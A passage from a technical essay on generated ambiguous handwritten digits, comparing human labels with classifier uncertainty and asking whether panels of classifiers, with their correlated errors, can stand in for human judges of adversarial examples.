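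If readers have a "no digit" button, most choose it for the scribble, so the scribble's gap is nearly as large as the clear 9's. A large gap therefore indicates a legible digit only if the most popular answer is a digit. Generator errors also have low entropy and a large gap, because readers agree on what they see even though it isn't what the researcher requested.

The gap between the top two answers and the entropy can rank images differently. Suppose 70% of readers see a 9 in one image and 30% see a 4. In another, 52% see a 9 and the rest divide equally among 4 and three other digits. The gap is 0.40 for both, but the entropy is 0.88 bits for the first and 1.96 for the second. Yet if a classifier labels both images 4, 30% of readers agree with it about the first and only 12% about the second. Reporting the share of readers who gave the classifier's answer as well would help in judging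 a particular mistake.

### Entropy from a handful of votes

Entropy estimates based on five or six votes per image are rough. If readers are evenly split between 4 and 9, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the entropy of six votes averages 0.86 bits and is zero about 3% of the time. Stray answers can instead make the estimate too high. If each reader has a 3% chance of pressing the wrong button for a clear 9, about one in six clear 9s will get at least one wrong vote out of six, and a single wrong vote gives an entropy of 0.65 bits.

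Vote shares also can't distinguish 100 readers who each hesitate between 4 and 9 from 50 who are sure of a 4 and 50 who are sure of a 9. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, avoided this problem by having readers answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every image. In one version of the scoring, a "yes" counts 1 and an "unsure" 0.5, and each reader's scores are scaled to add up to one. Someone who says yes to 9, is unsure about 4 and rejects the rest contributes 0.67 to 9 and 0.33 to 4. A reader who rejects all ten digits counts as seeing no digit.

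Averaging readers' answers gives a soft label, which records the share each possible answer received. This requires asking ten questions per image instead of one.

### Ambiguous to people or only to a classifier

*Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026), teaching slides from the Technical University of Denmark, defines aleatoric uncertainty as entropy above zero in the true distribution of labels for an image. This uncertainty is a property of the data and would remain even with a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is what a particular model doesn't know but could learn from better training. An ambiguous digit involves aleatoric uncertainty, while a clear 9 in unusual handwriting may cause only epistemic uncertainty.

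A classifier that gives an image a 50% probability of being a 4 and a 50% probability of being a 9 could be uncertain for either reason. The image lies on the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted digit changes from one to the other. Weiss and colleagues stress that this boundary is specific to one model.

People may also switch from one label to the other at a different point than a classifier does. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used generated pictures that change gradually from a duck into a rabbit. People switched closer to the middle of the series, while the classifiers were noticeably more likely to answer "rabbit". A picture that left one of these classifiers undecided would therefore tend to look more like a duck to people. The difference was smaller for a series from elephant to rabbit.

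High confidence isn't good evidence that an image is clear. Each MNIST training image has exactly one label, so training rewards a network for putting all its confidence on one digit, even when people would disagree about the image. The confidence also depends on the scale of the network's raw scores. If the raw score for 4 is one point higher than the score for 9 and the other digits score far lower, the standard softmax formula gives 73% to 4 and 27% to 9. Multiplying the raw scores by five changes the split to 99.3% and 0.7%, although the image and the predicted digit are the same. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) found that networks can even detect digits in images that are meaningless to people.

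Pavlovic and colleagues trained a small network on generated digits, once with the majority label for each image and once with the readers' soft labels. On images that divided readers, the network's average confidence in the main label was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.61 with soft labels. The images and the network design were the same, so the extra confidence came from the labels.

### AmbiGuess

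Ordinary datasets contain few ambiguous digits, so researchers generate them. Weiss and colleagues designed AmbiGuess to make images that would be ambiguous to an ideal observer, and not just to one badly trained classifier. It works on one pair of digits at a time:

1. An autoencoder learns from real 4s and 9s, say. Its encoder reduces each image to a point on a plane, and its decoder redraws the image from that point.
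2. A third network, the discriminator, helps push the 4s into one cluster and the 9s into another, with almost nothing in between. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits might have some other digit in that space. In one that Weiss and colleagues show, the path from 0 to 7 runs through the 4s.
3. The program divides the space between the clusters into a grid and discards cells whose centre clearly belongs to one digit. It samples more often from cells where a small step changes the picture a lot, which makes the images more varied.
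4. The decoder draws an image from each sampled point, and the discriminator provides a soft label.

The discriminator scores how well the point fits each cluster, and the program scales the two scores to add up to 100%, which gives the soft label. For example, scores of 0.3 for 4 and 0.2 for 9 become 60% and 40%. Weiss and colleagues kept test images only if the two percentages differed by at most 25 points, so the most uneven label allowed in the test set is 62.5% to 37.5%. They trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of digits, discarded any whose discriminator was unreliable, and generated 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

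These labels describe where a point lies between two clusters, but a point halfway between them may still decode to a clear digit. Weiss and colleagues show one such failure, in which the discriminator treated an obvious 0 with a barely visible line inside it as possibly a 1.

Four types of neural network were trained on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess digits, then tested on the ambiguous images. On average, their top two predictions were the intended pair of digits for 95% of the test images. Their top prediction matched the label only 53% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected if each image were a toss-up between two digits.

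But these networks had already seen thousands of labeled AmbiGuess images, so they could have learned what this generator's mixtures look like. Networks trained only on ordinary digits named the intended pair for 32% of the images. Weiss and colleagues expected these networks to do worse because they hadn't been trained on such images. Even so, the 95% is evidence that networks can learn the labels, not that a person would hesitate between the same two digits.

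There is little evidence from human judgments. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 random images themselves and considered only a few bad, but left a full human experiment to future work. Pavlovic and colleagues also inspected the set and rejected it for their own study because, in their view, most of the images combine about half the pixels of one digit with half of another's, which is not how handwritten digits become ambiguous. A reader might see such an image as two overlapping digits rather than one shape that could be either.

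### A third of the labels changed

Pavlovic and colleagues instead chose Ambiguous-MNIST, an older set by Mukhoti and colleagues. Its generator also blends the codes of two digits, and an MNIST classifier provides the labels. Pavlovic's team collected about six sets of human answers per image for roughly 2,500 of its digits and 3,000 from ordinary MNIST, choosing both samples to include many hard cases.

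| | Ordinary MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Readers fully agreed | 60% | 19% |
| Most popular label differed from the original | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of readers unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |

So about a fifth of the supposedly ambiguous digits were clear to everyone who saw them. The 33% is harder to interpret, because the top label can change even when the classifier and the readers nearly agree. If an image could equally be a 4 or a 9, the classifier may slightly favour 4 and the readers 9. The images on which readers fully agreed provide better evidence that some of the original labels were wrong. When Pavlovic and colleagues trained with the readers' majority labels instead of the original ones, accuracy on those images rose by 9 to 15 percentage points. Such a rise would be unlikely if the original labels had been right about the clear digits.

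Networks trained on the original labels also learned almost nothing about which images people found unclear. For one of the networks, the correlation between its confidence in an image and the share of unsure readers was −0.10. Training on the readers' soft labels strengthened the correlation to −0.72, so the network was much less confident where people were unsure. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that the result applies to this way of making images and labels, and that better methods might come closer to human judgement.

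### AmbiGAN and the average of 50 classifiers

AmbiGAN builds on GASTeN, a method for generating realistic images near one classifier's decision boundary. GASTeN first trains an ordinary GAN, then continues training with an added penalty for images that the classifier finds easy. In the revised version, *GASTeNv2*, the part of the penalty that depends on the image is

(C(G(z)) − 0.5)² / 2σ²

Here C(G(z)) is the classifier's score for the generated image, from 0 for one digit to 1 for the other, and σ² sets the tolerance for scores away from 0.5. If σ² is 0.1, a score of 0.5 gets no penalty and a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.8. The penalty depends on the chosen classifier, so a clear 9 gets no penalty if this classifier scores it at 0.5.

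In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues tried to remove that dependence by replacing C with the average score of 50 classifiers of different designs, trained on separate parts of the data. They call an image universally ambiguous when different classifiers all give it low-confidence predictions. For digits, they tested only 8s against 9s, because the method handles two classes at a time.

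An average near 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the individual classifiers are unsure. If 25 classifiers score an image 0.99 and the other 25 score it 0.01, the average is 0.5 although every classifier is confident. Checking the spread of the 50 scores would show whether they are split this way.

The definition also assumes that the 50 classifiers represent all others, which Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge may be an oversimplification. Using the images as ambiguous digits further assumes that classifiers are unsure about the same images as people. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 8s and 9s, so an even split would leave each classifier with only about 240. All 50 could be unsure about an image simply because each was trained on so few examples.

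Teixeira and colleagues then tested two larger networks on the images. ConvNext, which distinguished real 8s from 9s with 99.95% accuracy, had an average confidence of about 98% on the supposedly ambiguous digits. ViT, with 99.07% accuracy, had an average confidence of about 89%. They conclude that both networks are overconfident, ConvNext more so. They may be right, and they find the printed examples ambiguous. But if many of the images are clear to people, the more accurate network may just be better at classifying them. The researchers suggest human labelling as a further check, which would help decide between the two explanations.

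### How people read variMNIST

Wei and colleagues did collect human labels, for a set of generated digits called variMNIST. They used a diffusion model and nudged each image toward a class boundary as the model removed the noise. They defined the boundary in two ways, with about 10,000 images for each:

- Under uncertainty guidance, one classifier had to divide its confidence between two chosen digits, with more than 40% on each.
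- Under controversial guidance, two classifiers had to disagree, one giving more than 90% to the first digit and the other more than 90% to the second.

Wei and colleagues used five classifiers, from a simple logistic regression with 92.7% accuracy on MNIST to a network with 98.9%. To exclude scribbles, they asked other participants whether generated images were digits, then trained a network to predict the share who would say yes. They kept only images with a predicted share above 0.5, which still allows images that nearly half of people would reject. In the main experiment, participants could answer only with a digit from 0 to 9, so anyone who saw no digit had to guess.

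Of 400 participants, 154 got fewer than seven of ten ordinary MNIST digits right, and Wei and colleagues excluded them. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, just under six per image. (An appendix gives the totals as 123,000 and 19,952.)

The entropy of participants' answers was near zero for about half the images and mostly between 0.5 and 2 for the rest. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness, since participants could misread three of the ten ordinary digits and stay in the study. If participants carelessly gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, 47% of unambiguous digits would get at least one wrong answer in six.

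The results for particular pairs of digits are more convincing. Wei and colleagues count an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers are one of the two intended digits and each of those digits gets at least 10%. With six votes, a 5–1 split between the two digits is enough. More than 35% of the images succeeded for 4 and 9, 1 and 7, and 1 and 2, but fewer than 3% did for 2 and 9, 1 and 8, and 7 and 8. Careless answers should produce successes for every pair, and perhaps especially for 7 and 8, which are next to each other on a keyboard. The rate of over 35% for 4 and 9 must therefore mostly reflect real disagreement. The low rates for other pairs suggest that a generator can't make every pair of digits look alike.

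Across all pairs, about 80% of the images either succeeded or led people to one of the two intended digits. For the other 20%, too many people saw something else. Controversial guidance divided people more often than uncertainty guidance, so on this evidence a single classifier's uncertainty is a weaker sign of human disagreement than disagreement between classifiers.

### Predicting individual readers

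Before further training, the entropy of one network's scores had a rank correlation of just 0.08 with the entropy of the human answers. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues required many of the images to meet fixed confidence limits for that same network. After training on the human answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. A network can therefore learn which digits people disagree about, although its original confidence was almost no guide to this. The high correlation is also further evidence that the disagreement isn't just careless clicking, because no network could predict careless clicks from the image.

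Wei and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. Training on everyone's answers raised accuracy on variMNIST by about 20 percentage points. Tuning to one participant added about 5 points on that person's answers, and it helped for 241 of the 246 participants. This gain came mainly on the images people disagreed on most. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences between readers, such as one person regularly seeing a 9 where another sees a 4.

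In a follow-up with 18 people, Wei and colleagues generated digits meant to make two particular participants give different answers. Pairs disagreed on these digits only about 3 percentage points more often than on the original images. When they did disagree, both people gave the intended answers about 12 percentage points more often. The method can exploit differences between readers, but not very reliably.

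These differences make the choice of labellers more important, because five people with similar reading habits could agree on a digit that others would dispute. Nationality may not matter much, though. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited readers from the United States, France and Germany because handwriting differs between those countries, especially for 1s and 7s, but found no notable regional differences in the readers' answers.

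### Equal accuracy, different answers

In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) compared human volunteers with various networks on GAN images that change gradually from one MNIST digit to another. Networks with equal test accuracy behaved differently on these images. Test accuracy depends mostly on clear digits, so it is a poor guide to where a network switches from 4 to 9.

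Vlaar also trained the networks several times. On images that people found difficult, the more accurate networks' predictions varied less between runs. A good classifier may therefore label a digit as a 4 in every run even when people can't agree on it, so consistent predictions would not show that the image is a clear 4.

### Ambiguous digits as a control set

To test a method for recognising true adversarial examples, researchers can run it on digits known to be ambiguous. It should reject all of them, because a classifier that gives one of the two plausible answers has made an excusable error at worst.

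Suppose a method accepts as adversarial examples 90% of the clear 9s that a classifier labels 4, but also 60% of the digits that readers split evenly between 4 and 9. It would look good if tested only on clear digits. In a batch of 100 misclassified images, 70 of them clear and 30 ambiguous, it would accept 81 as adversarial examples, 18 of which would be ambiguous.

The control digits need to resemble the cases the method will judge. If the classifier labels a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 as a 4, the researcher can record the requested label as 9, so the image looks like a successful attack. A method that trusts the requested label would then accept every control image, and a majority vote of five would accept about half of the evenly split ones. The test should also include clear digits that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise a method that rejected everything would pass.

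In a related test, Weiss and colleagues measured how well 16 detection methods separated troublesome inputs from ordinary digits, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The entropy of the classifier's scores reached 0.97 for ambiguous digits and 0.79 for digits altered by standard attacks. Because entropy tends to rise for both, a researcher can't tell from a high value which kind an image is. A method based on how unusual the network's internal activity is seems better suited to telling them apart, since it scored 0.94 on the altered digits and only 0.31 on the ambiguous ones.

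However, Weiss and colleagues had trained the networks on AmbiGuess images, so the training data included ambiguous digits but not altered ones. To a classifier trained only on ordinary MNIST, ambiguous digits might look as unusual as adversarial ones. The 0.94 also may not apply to digits generated from scratch, because the attacks altered existing images.

Images that people have labelled, such as variMNIST or the digits relabelled by Pavlovic and colleagues, make a safer control set than images whose ambiguity rests on a network's output. But selecting images that split six readers 3–3 will include some fairly clear digits by chance. If 80% of people would call an image a 9, six votes will still split evenly about 8% of the time, compared with 31% for an image that divides people equally. If the fairly clear images are four times as common as the equally divided ones, they will make up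 about half of the selected set. Collecting new votes on the selected images and keeping only those that also divide the new readers would remove most of the fairly clear ones.

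## Can other classifiers take the place of human labellers?

Human labels cost money, so it would help if other classifiers could supply them. The test is to take an image that the target classifier got wrong and show it to a panel, a set of classifiers that played no part in making it. Suppose the generator was asked for a 9 and the target classifier answered 4. Each explanation predicts different answers from the panel:

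| Explanation | Expected answers | How the panel could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| True adversarial example | Mostly 9 | The image fools the panel too, and it answers 4 |
| Generator error (a clear 4) | Mostly 4 | The panel misreads a clear 4 as a 9, which should be rare |
| Ambiguous digit | Divided between 4 and 9 | The classifiers all switch from 4 to 9 at about the same point, so they agree |
| Invalid image | Scattered over several digits | The classifiers find the same digit in a scribble |

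If the panel labels the image a 9, a generator error is unlikely, because the classifiers aren't given the requested digit and would all have to misread a clear 4 in the same way. But the image may still be ambiguous, and the classifiers may just happen to label it a 9. If the panel labels it a 4, either the generator drew a 4, which makes it a failed attack, or the image is a clear 9 that fools the other classifiers as well as the target, which makes it an unusually strong attack.

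A panel's value therefore depends on how often it recognises a true adversarial example and how often it wrongly approves an ambiguous digit. Researchers have measured the first rate much better than the second.

### Classifiers that helped make the image

Checking neural networks against each other is an idea from software testing. In differential testing, engineers give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and look for different outputs. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey, links this to N-version programming, in which engineers write several versions of a program from one specification so that the combination tolerates faults better. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought differential testing to neural networks, using several networks as "cross-referencing oracles" so that nobody would have to label the test images.

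DeepXplore starts from a real image that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random, then adjusts the image to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c], with the sum taken over all networks k other than j

F_k(x)[c] is network k's score for the original class, and λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes network j away from that class. Another term favours images that activate parts of the networks that earlier tests did not. For MNIST, Pei and colleagues used three networks from the LeNet family, with accuracies between 98.3% and 99.0%. If the seed is a 9, the search ends when one LeNet classifies the image differently from the other two.

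*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out the main weakness of differential testing, which is that a disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong. A majority vote is poor evidence here that the image still shows a 9, because the search favoured images that the other two LeNets still classified as 9, so their agreement is partly a product of the search.

DeepXplore relies on restricted edits to preserve the label. It may change the brightness of the whole image, alter one small rectangle, or darken many tiny patches. These limits help, but they don't guarantee that a digit keeps its label. MNIST digits are light on a dark background, so darkening a patch erases ink, and a 9 that loses the top of its loop looks a lot like a 4.

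The auxiliary classifier in an AC-GAN attack has the same problem, because the full loss that Song and colleagues proposed is lower for images that this classifier gives the requested label. If the attacker wants a 9 that the target classifier labels 4, the attack searches for an image that the target labels 4 and the auxiliary classifier labels 9. A clear 9 that fools the target meets both conditions, but so does a clear 4 that fools the auxiliary classifier. The auxiliary classifier will label the result 9 in either case, because the search continues until it does.

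Song and colleagues hypothesised that the auxiliary classifier's errors are relatively uncorrelated with the target's. Low correlation on ordinary images wouldn't solve the problem, since the search can target the unusual images on which the two disagree. Song and colleagues left the auxiliary classifier out of the loss for their MNIST attacks, but they had already used it to train the generator to draw digits that it would label as requested. Dunn and colleagues also used a similar classifier while tuning their generator. Both classifiers are useful for training a generator but are poor judges of the images it produces.

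An outside panel of classifiers can lose its independence in the same way. If a researcher tries twenty generators and publishes the one whose images the panel approves most often, the panel's results have influenced which images are published.

### Digits that people had already confirmed

Song and colleagues ran the best available check of how often other classifiers recognise a true adversarial example. Their target was a robust network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. Song's team generated 9,000 images, 100 for each of the 90 combinations of requested digit and wrong answer, and kept the about 7,700 on which most workers confirmed the requested digit. They then ran five other classifiers on these images, and repeated the experiment with images that included noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

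The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Judge | Ordinary test digits | Confirmed adversarial digits | Confirmed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, trained on attacked images | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' certified classifier | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
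| Kolter and Wong's certified classifier | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, three of the five classifiers agreed with people on more than 92% of the images. This is encouraging for the panel test. It also suggests that the target's errors were real mistakes, since ordinary networks could read most of the same digits.

Test accuracy was a poor guide to how well a classifier would judge the images. Kolter and Wong's classifier correctly classified 98.2% of ordinary digits but only 63.0% of the confirmed digits with noise. Similarity of design was also a poor guide, because the judge with the target's own architecture did best on the images without noise. Both certified classifiers did worse than the ordinary networks on these images. But the ResNet trained on attacked images did about as well as the ordinary ResNet, so robust training doesn't always produce a bad judge.

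The noise lowered the accuracy of four classifiers used as judges by 9 to 21 percentage points. People had confirmed every image in both sets, so illegible digits can't explain much of this drop. The likely explanation is transfer, since much of the noise that the search chose to fool the target also fooled the other classifiers. A panel of these classifiers would therefore have rejected many successful attacks as generator errors or ambiguous digits.

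Song and colleagues report each judge's accuracy separately, which isn't enough to work out how accurate a majority vote would have been. If the five judges made unrelated errors, at least three would be right on about 99% of the images without noise and 91% of those with it. But if their errors fell on the same images as often as possible, a majority would be right on only 83% and 59%. The researchers could have found the actual figures by counting the votes on each image.

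The experiment also can't show how often a panel wrongly approves an ambiguous digit, because Song and colleagues removed the images that people hadn't confirmed before running the judges on the rest. A judge that always repeated the requested digit without looking at the image would have scored 100%. Running the five classifiers on the roughly 1,300 rejected images would have been a useful comparison. If they had returned the requested label on most of those too, their approval would mean very little. Digits that people are known to disagree about would make an even better test.

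The confirmed images may also include some doubtful ones, because an image needed only three votes out of five. If some of the judges' errors are on those images, the judges are slightly better than the table indicates.

### Transfer between robust classifiers

Dunn and colleagues ran a larger transfer experiment, but without removing the images that people couldn't confirm. They tuned a generator against each of six classifiers and generated about 20,000 misclassified images for each. Then they ran the other five classifiers on every set. Five of the six have guarantees against small pixel changes. One is Kolter and Wong's, and the other four, MT-A to MT-D, come from a training method called MixTrain. The sixth is a simple network with no protection.

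Each row below is a judge, and each column is the set of images made to fool one classifier. Each cell is the percentage of those images on which the judge's answer differed from the requested label.

| Judge | Made to fool Kolter and Wong | Made to fool MT-A | Made to fool MT-B | Made to fool MT-C | Made to fool MT-D | Made to fool Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Wong | – | 19.5 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
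| MT-A | 20.2 | – | 4.8 | 47.6 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| MT-B | 18.4 | 14.1 | – | 13.9 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| MT-C | 9.0 | 13.3 | 1.6 | – | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| MT-D | 60.7 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 67.8 | – | 48.0 |
| Simple | 16.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.1 | 1.7 | – |

MT-D is clearly a bad judge. It gave 48% to 68% of the images in every set a different label from the one requested. This includes the images made to fool the simple network, which the other robust classifiers nearly always labelled as requested. Transfer from one target can't be the main cause, since this happened with all five. Most of the images can't be unreadable either, because other classifiers labelled them as the requested digits. MT-D seems to have general trouble with the output of these generators.

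MT-D's architecture doesn't explain its poor results, since MT-C has the same architecture and was the best judge in the table, with errors between 1.3% and 13.3%. A strong guarantee isn't enough to explain them either, since MT-B was trained for the same pixel limit of 0.3 and did far better. Someone who picked MT-D for a panel from its description would not have known that it would judge poorly.

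The other judges' results are harder to interpret. Kolter and Wong's classifier, MT-A and MT-C all have guarantees for a pixel limit of 0.1. Each misclassified 9% to 48% of the images made to fool the other two, but only 1% to 7% of the images made to fool the remaining three classifiers. This looks like transfer between classifiers with similar training. However, MT-B and the simple network also did worse on most of the images made to fool those with the 0.1 guarantees, so some of the images may have been harder to read.

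One comparison partly separates the two explanations. MT-A disagreed with the requested label on 47.6% of the images made to fool MT-C, while MT-B disagreed on 13.9%. So for at least 33.7% of the images, MT-B's label matched the requested digit and MT-A's did not. Most of MT-A's errors on this set are probably due to transfer or to its own weaknesses, rather than to unreadable digits.

People confirmed the requested digit in 80% of their judgements of images made to fool Kolter and Wong's classifier, and MT-A returned it for 79.8% of the images. These similar totals don't show that MT-A judges digits as people do, because they could be approving different images. Suppose people confirm 800 of 1,000 images and reject the other 200. A classifier that approves 798 might approve only images that people confirmed, or it might approve all 200 that they rejected and only 598 that they confirmed.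 To measure how often MT-A agrees with people, we need to know which images each approved.

Classifiers may approve too many images, judging by those made to fool the simple network. Four classifiers (Kolter and Wong's, MT-A, MT-B and MT-C) each gave the requested label to between 97.3% and 98.7% of these images. When Dunn and colleagues showed people images made to fool what appears to be the same network, 90% of the answers matched the requested label. Some of the remaining 10% may be careless answers, or single dissenting votes on digits that most people would confirm. But nearly all the workers passed the check with known labels, so the classifiers probably approved at least a few images that people would read differently.

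The table also doesn't show which wrong label each judge gave. If MT-A and the target both label a requested 9 as a 4, the cause may be transfer or a generator error. If the target labels it a 4 and MT-A labels it a 7, ambiguity or a malformed digit is more likely. Publishing the judges' labels as well as their error rates would make the panel test more informative without further testing.

### When judges make the same mistakes

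Adding judges to a panel helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each misread 10% of clear 9s. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three misread a given 9 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they always misread the same images, the chance is one in ten.

| Judges who answer 9 | Images if errors are independent | Images if errors are fully shared |
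|---|---|---|
| All three | 729 | 900 |
| Two | 243 | 0 |
| One | 27 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 100 |

A majority vote of the three judges gets 972 images right if their errors are independent, but only 900 if their errors are fully shared, which is no better than one judge alone. Judges with fully shared errors also look more reliable, because they always agree. Requiring a unanimous vote would not reveal their mistake on the 100 clear 9s that all three reject.

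Disagreement within a panel is therefore not a safe way to estimate its error rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) discusses this problem for language models. Methods that estimate errors from agreement usually assume that models err independently given the correct answer, and these methods fail when models share errors. In the table, the panel with fully shared errors would appear to have no errors.

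Real panels fall between the two columns. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what their votes are worth. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models answered questions with known labels, and the average correlation was 0.391. The formula gives 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

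Image classifiers share errors as well. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found a strong correlation between the errors of two neural networks on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and suggests that similar architectures tend to produce similar errors. Classifiers with different architectures can also share errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten very different classifiers on images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. The average overlap between two classifiers' misclassified pixels was 0.471, and it rose to 0.537 among the four strongest. In one training run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of which belonged to just two classes. Most of these errors persisted after retraining, with all ten classifiers misclassifying 1,156 of these pixels in all five runs.

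Digit classifiers are likely to share errors too, because most are trained on the same 60,000 MNIST images. If an unusual style of 9 is missing from those images, classifiers trained on them may all misread it. They also learn from the same labelling mistakes. An attack that searches for images that fool one classifier also selects the images on which a similar classifier is most likely to fail. Two classifiers' errors may therefore be much less correlated on ordinary test digits than on digits made to fool one of them.

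If ten classifiers all read an image labelled 9 as a 4, they may not have made an error, because the label may be wrong or the digit may be ambiguous. Correlations between errors depend on which answers the researcher treats as correct, so ambiguous images can make classifiers look more alike than they are.

Correlated errors also make an attack seem less successful than it was. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model grades another, it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. This inflates the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same provider or family. Similarly, a judge that shares the target classifier's weakness will also label a clear 9 as a 4, and the researcher will count the target's mistake as a generator error.

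### Digits designed to divide classifiers

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used human judgments to test classifiers, the reverse of the panel test. They made images on which two classifiers strongly disagreed, then asked people which classifier was right.

They used nine MNIST classifiers and compared them two at a time. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image until classifier A saw, say, a 9 but not a 4, and classifier B saw a 4 but not a 9. The score for such an image is the smallest of four numbers:

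- A's probability for 9
- one minus A's probability for 4
- B's probability for 4
- one minus B's probability for 9

If A gives 90% to 9 and 5% to 4, while B gives 80% to 4 and 10% to 9, the score is 0.80. Because the score is a minimum, it is high only when both classifiers are confident. Golan and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.75 as controversial enough.

They chose 720 of these images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and added 100 real MNIST digits. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so a person could report seeing both a 4 and a 9, or no digit at all. The researchers changed the classifiers' outputs so that their scores didn't have to add up to 100% either, then correlated each classifier's scores with each person's ratings.

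The table shows seven of the nine classifiers. The correlations come from the supplement to *Controversial stimuli*.

| Classifier | MNIST test error | Correlation with people, controversial images | Correlation with people, real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG (ordinary network) | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| CapsuleNet | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 1.47% | 0.459 | 0.890 |
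| Network trained on ℓ2 attacks | 1.07% | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| CapsuleNet, judging by reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian KDE | 3.21% | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 |

ABS, the classifier that Schott and colleagues built, best predicted people's judgments of the controversial images. It is a generative classifier, meaning that it models the images of each digit. Gaussian KDE, a much simpler generative classifier, came second. It measures how close an image's pixels are to those of the training images for each digit. CapsuleNet had the lowest test error of all nine classifiers but was one of the worst at predicting people's judgments of the controversial images.

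The images help explain the difference. When Golan and colleagues set two ordinary networks against each other, the images usually meant nothing to people, even though one network confidently classified them as one digit and the other as another. When they set an ordinary network against a generative one, the image almost always showed a recognisable digit, which matched the generative network's classification. In one example, the small VGG classified the image as a 0, while ABS and the researchers classified it as a 9.

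Training the ordinary network on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of non-digits raised its correlation on controversial images only from 0.434 to 0.498. It still detected digits in images that people couldn't read. Ten separate networks, one for each digit, didn't solve the problem, and neither did features from a larger network trained on photographs.

The ranking was very different on real handwriting, where the two generative classifiers correlated least with people's ratings out of the nine. ABS still labelled 99% of test digits correctly, so its low correlation probably comes from how it spreads its scores over the digits rather than from choosing the wrong digit. On the whole set, the average ratings of the other participants predicted each person's ratings better than any classifier did.

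Digits generated by a GAN or diffusion model usually look much more like real handwriting than images grown from noise do, so it isn't obvious which ranking applies to them. Golan and colleagues partly tested this by starting the search from real 3s, 7s and 8s instead of noise. ABS still appeared to match human perception best, but they only compared a few sets of images by eye and didn't run another experiment with participants. It is safest to include both kinds of classifier in a panel, because ordinary networks are very accurate on normal-looking digits, while a generative classifier is less likely to confidently classify a scribble as a digit.

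Golan and colleagues argue that when two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. This is true if the image has only one correct label. If a digit is ambiguous, one classifier may answer 4 and another 9, and both answers may be acceptable, although both classifiers are wrong to be confident. The researchers acknowledge that people found some of their images ambiguous, and that two classifiers may also make the same mistake. Disagreement can therefore help select images for people to label, but it can't determine what the images show.

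### Choosing the judges

The most accurate classifiers don't necessarily make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using language models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and a measure of the diversity of their errors rose by 25% to 56%. The models they removed were strong but largely gave the same answers as the other members.

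The same study gives a reason not to use a panel to measure ambiguity. Each item had many human labels, so Li and colleagues could compare the spread of the models' answers with that of people's answers. All 32 models together matched the human distribution only about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human answers would. They estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise that figure above about 4. Digit classifiers may do better or worse, but a panel that splits 16 to 16 between 4 and 9 doesn't establish that people would also split evenly.

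Grouping related classifiers by family when counting votes helps only a little with correlated errors, because errors are also correlated between families. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this approach with 17 models from eight families that answer questions about photographs. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. Giving each family one vote corrected about a quarter of those cases, but it also made the panel 1.5 percentage points less accurate on the much larger group of easy questions, which cancelled the gain. A version that gave stronger families more weight improved overall accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2%.

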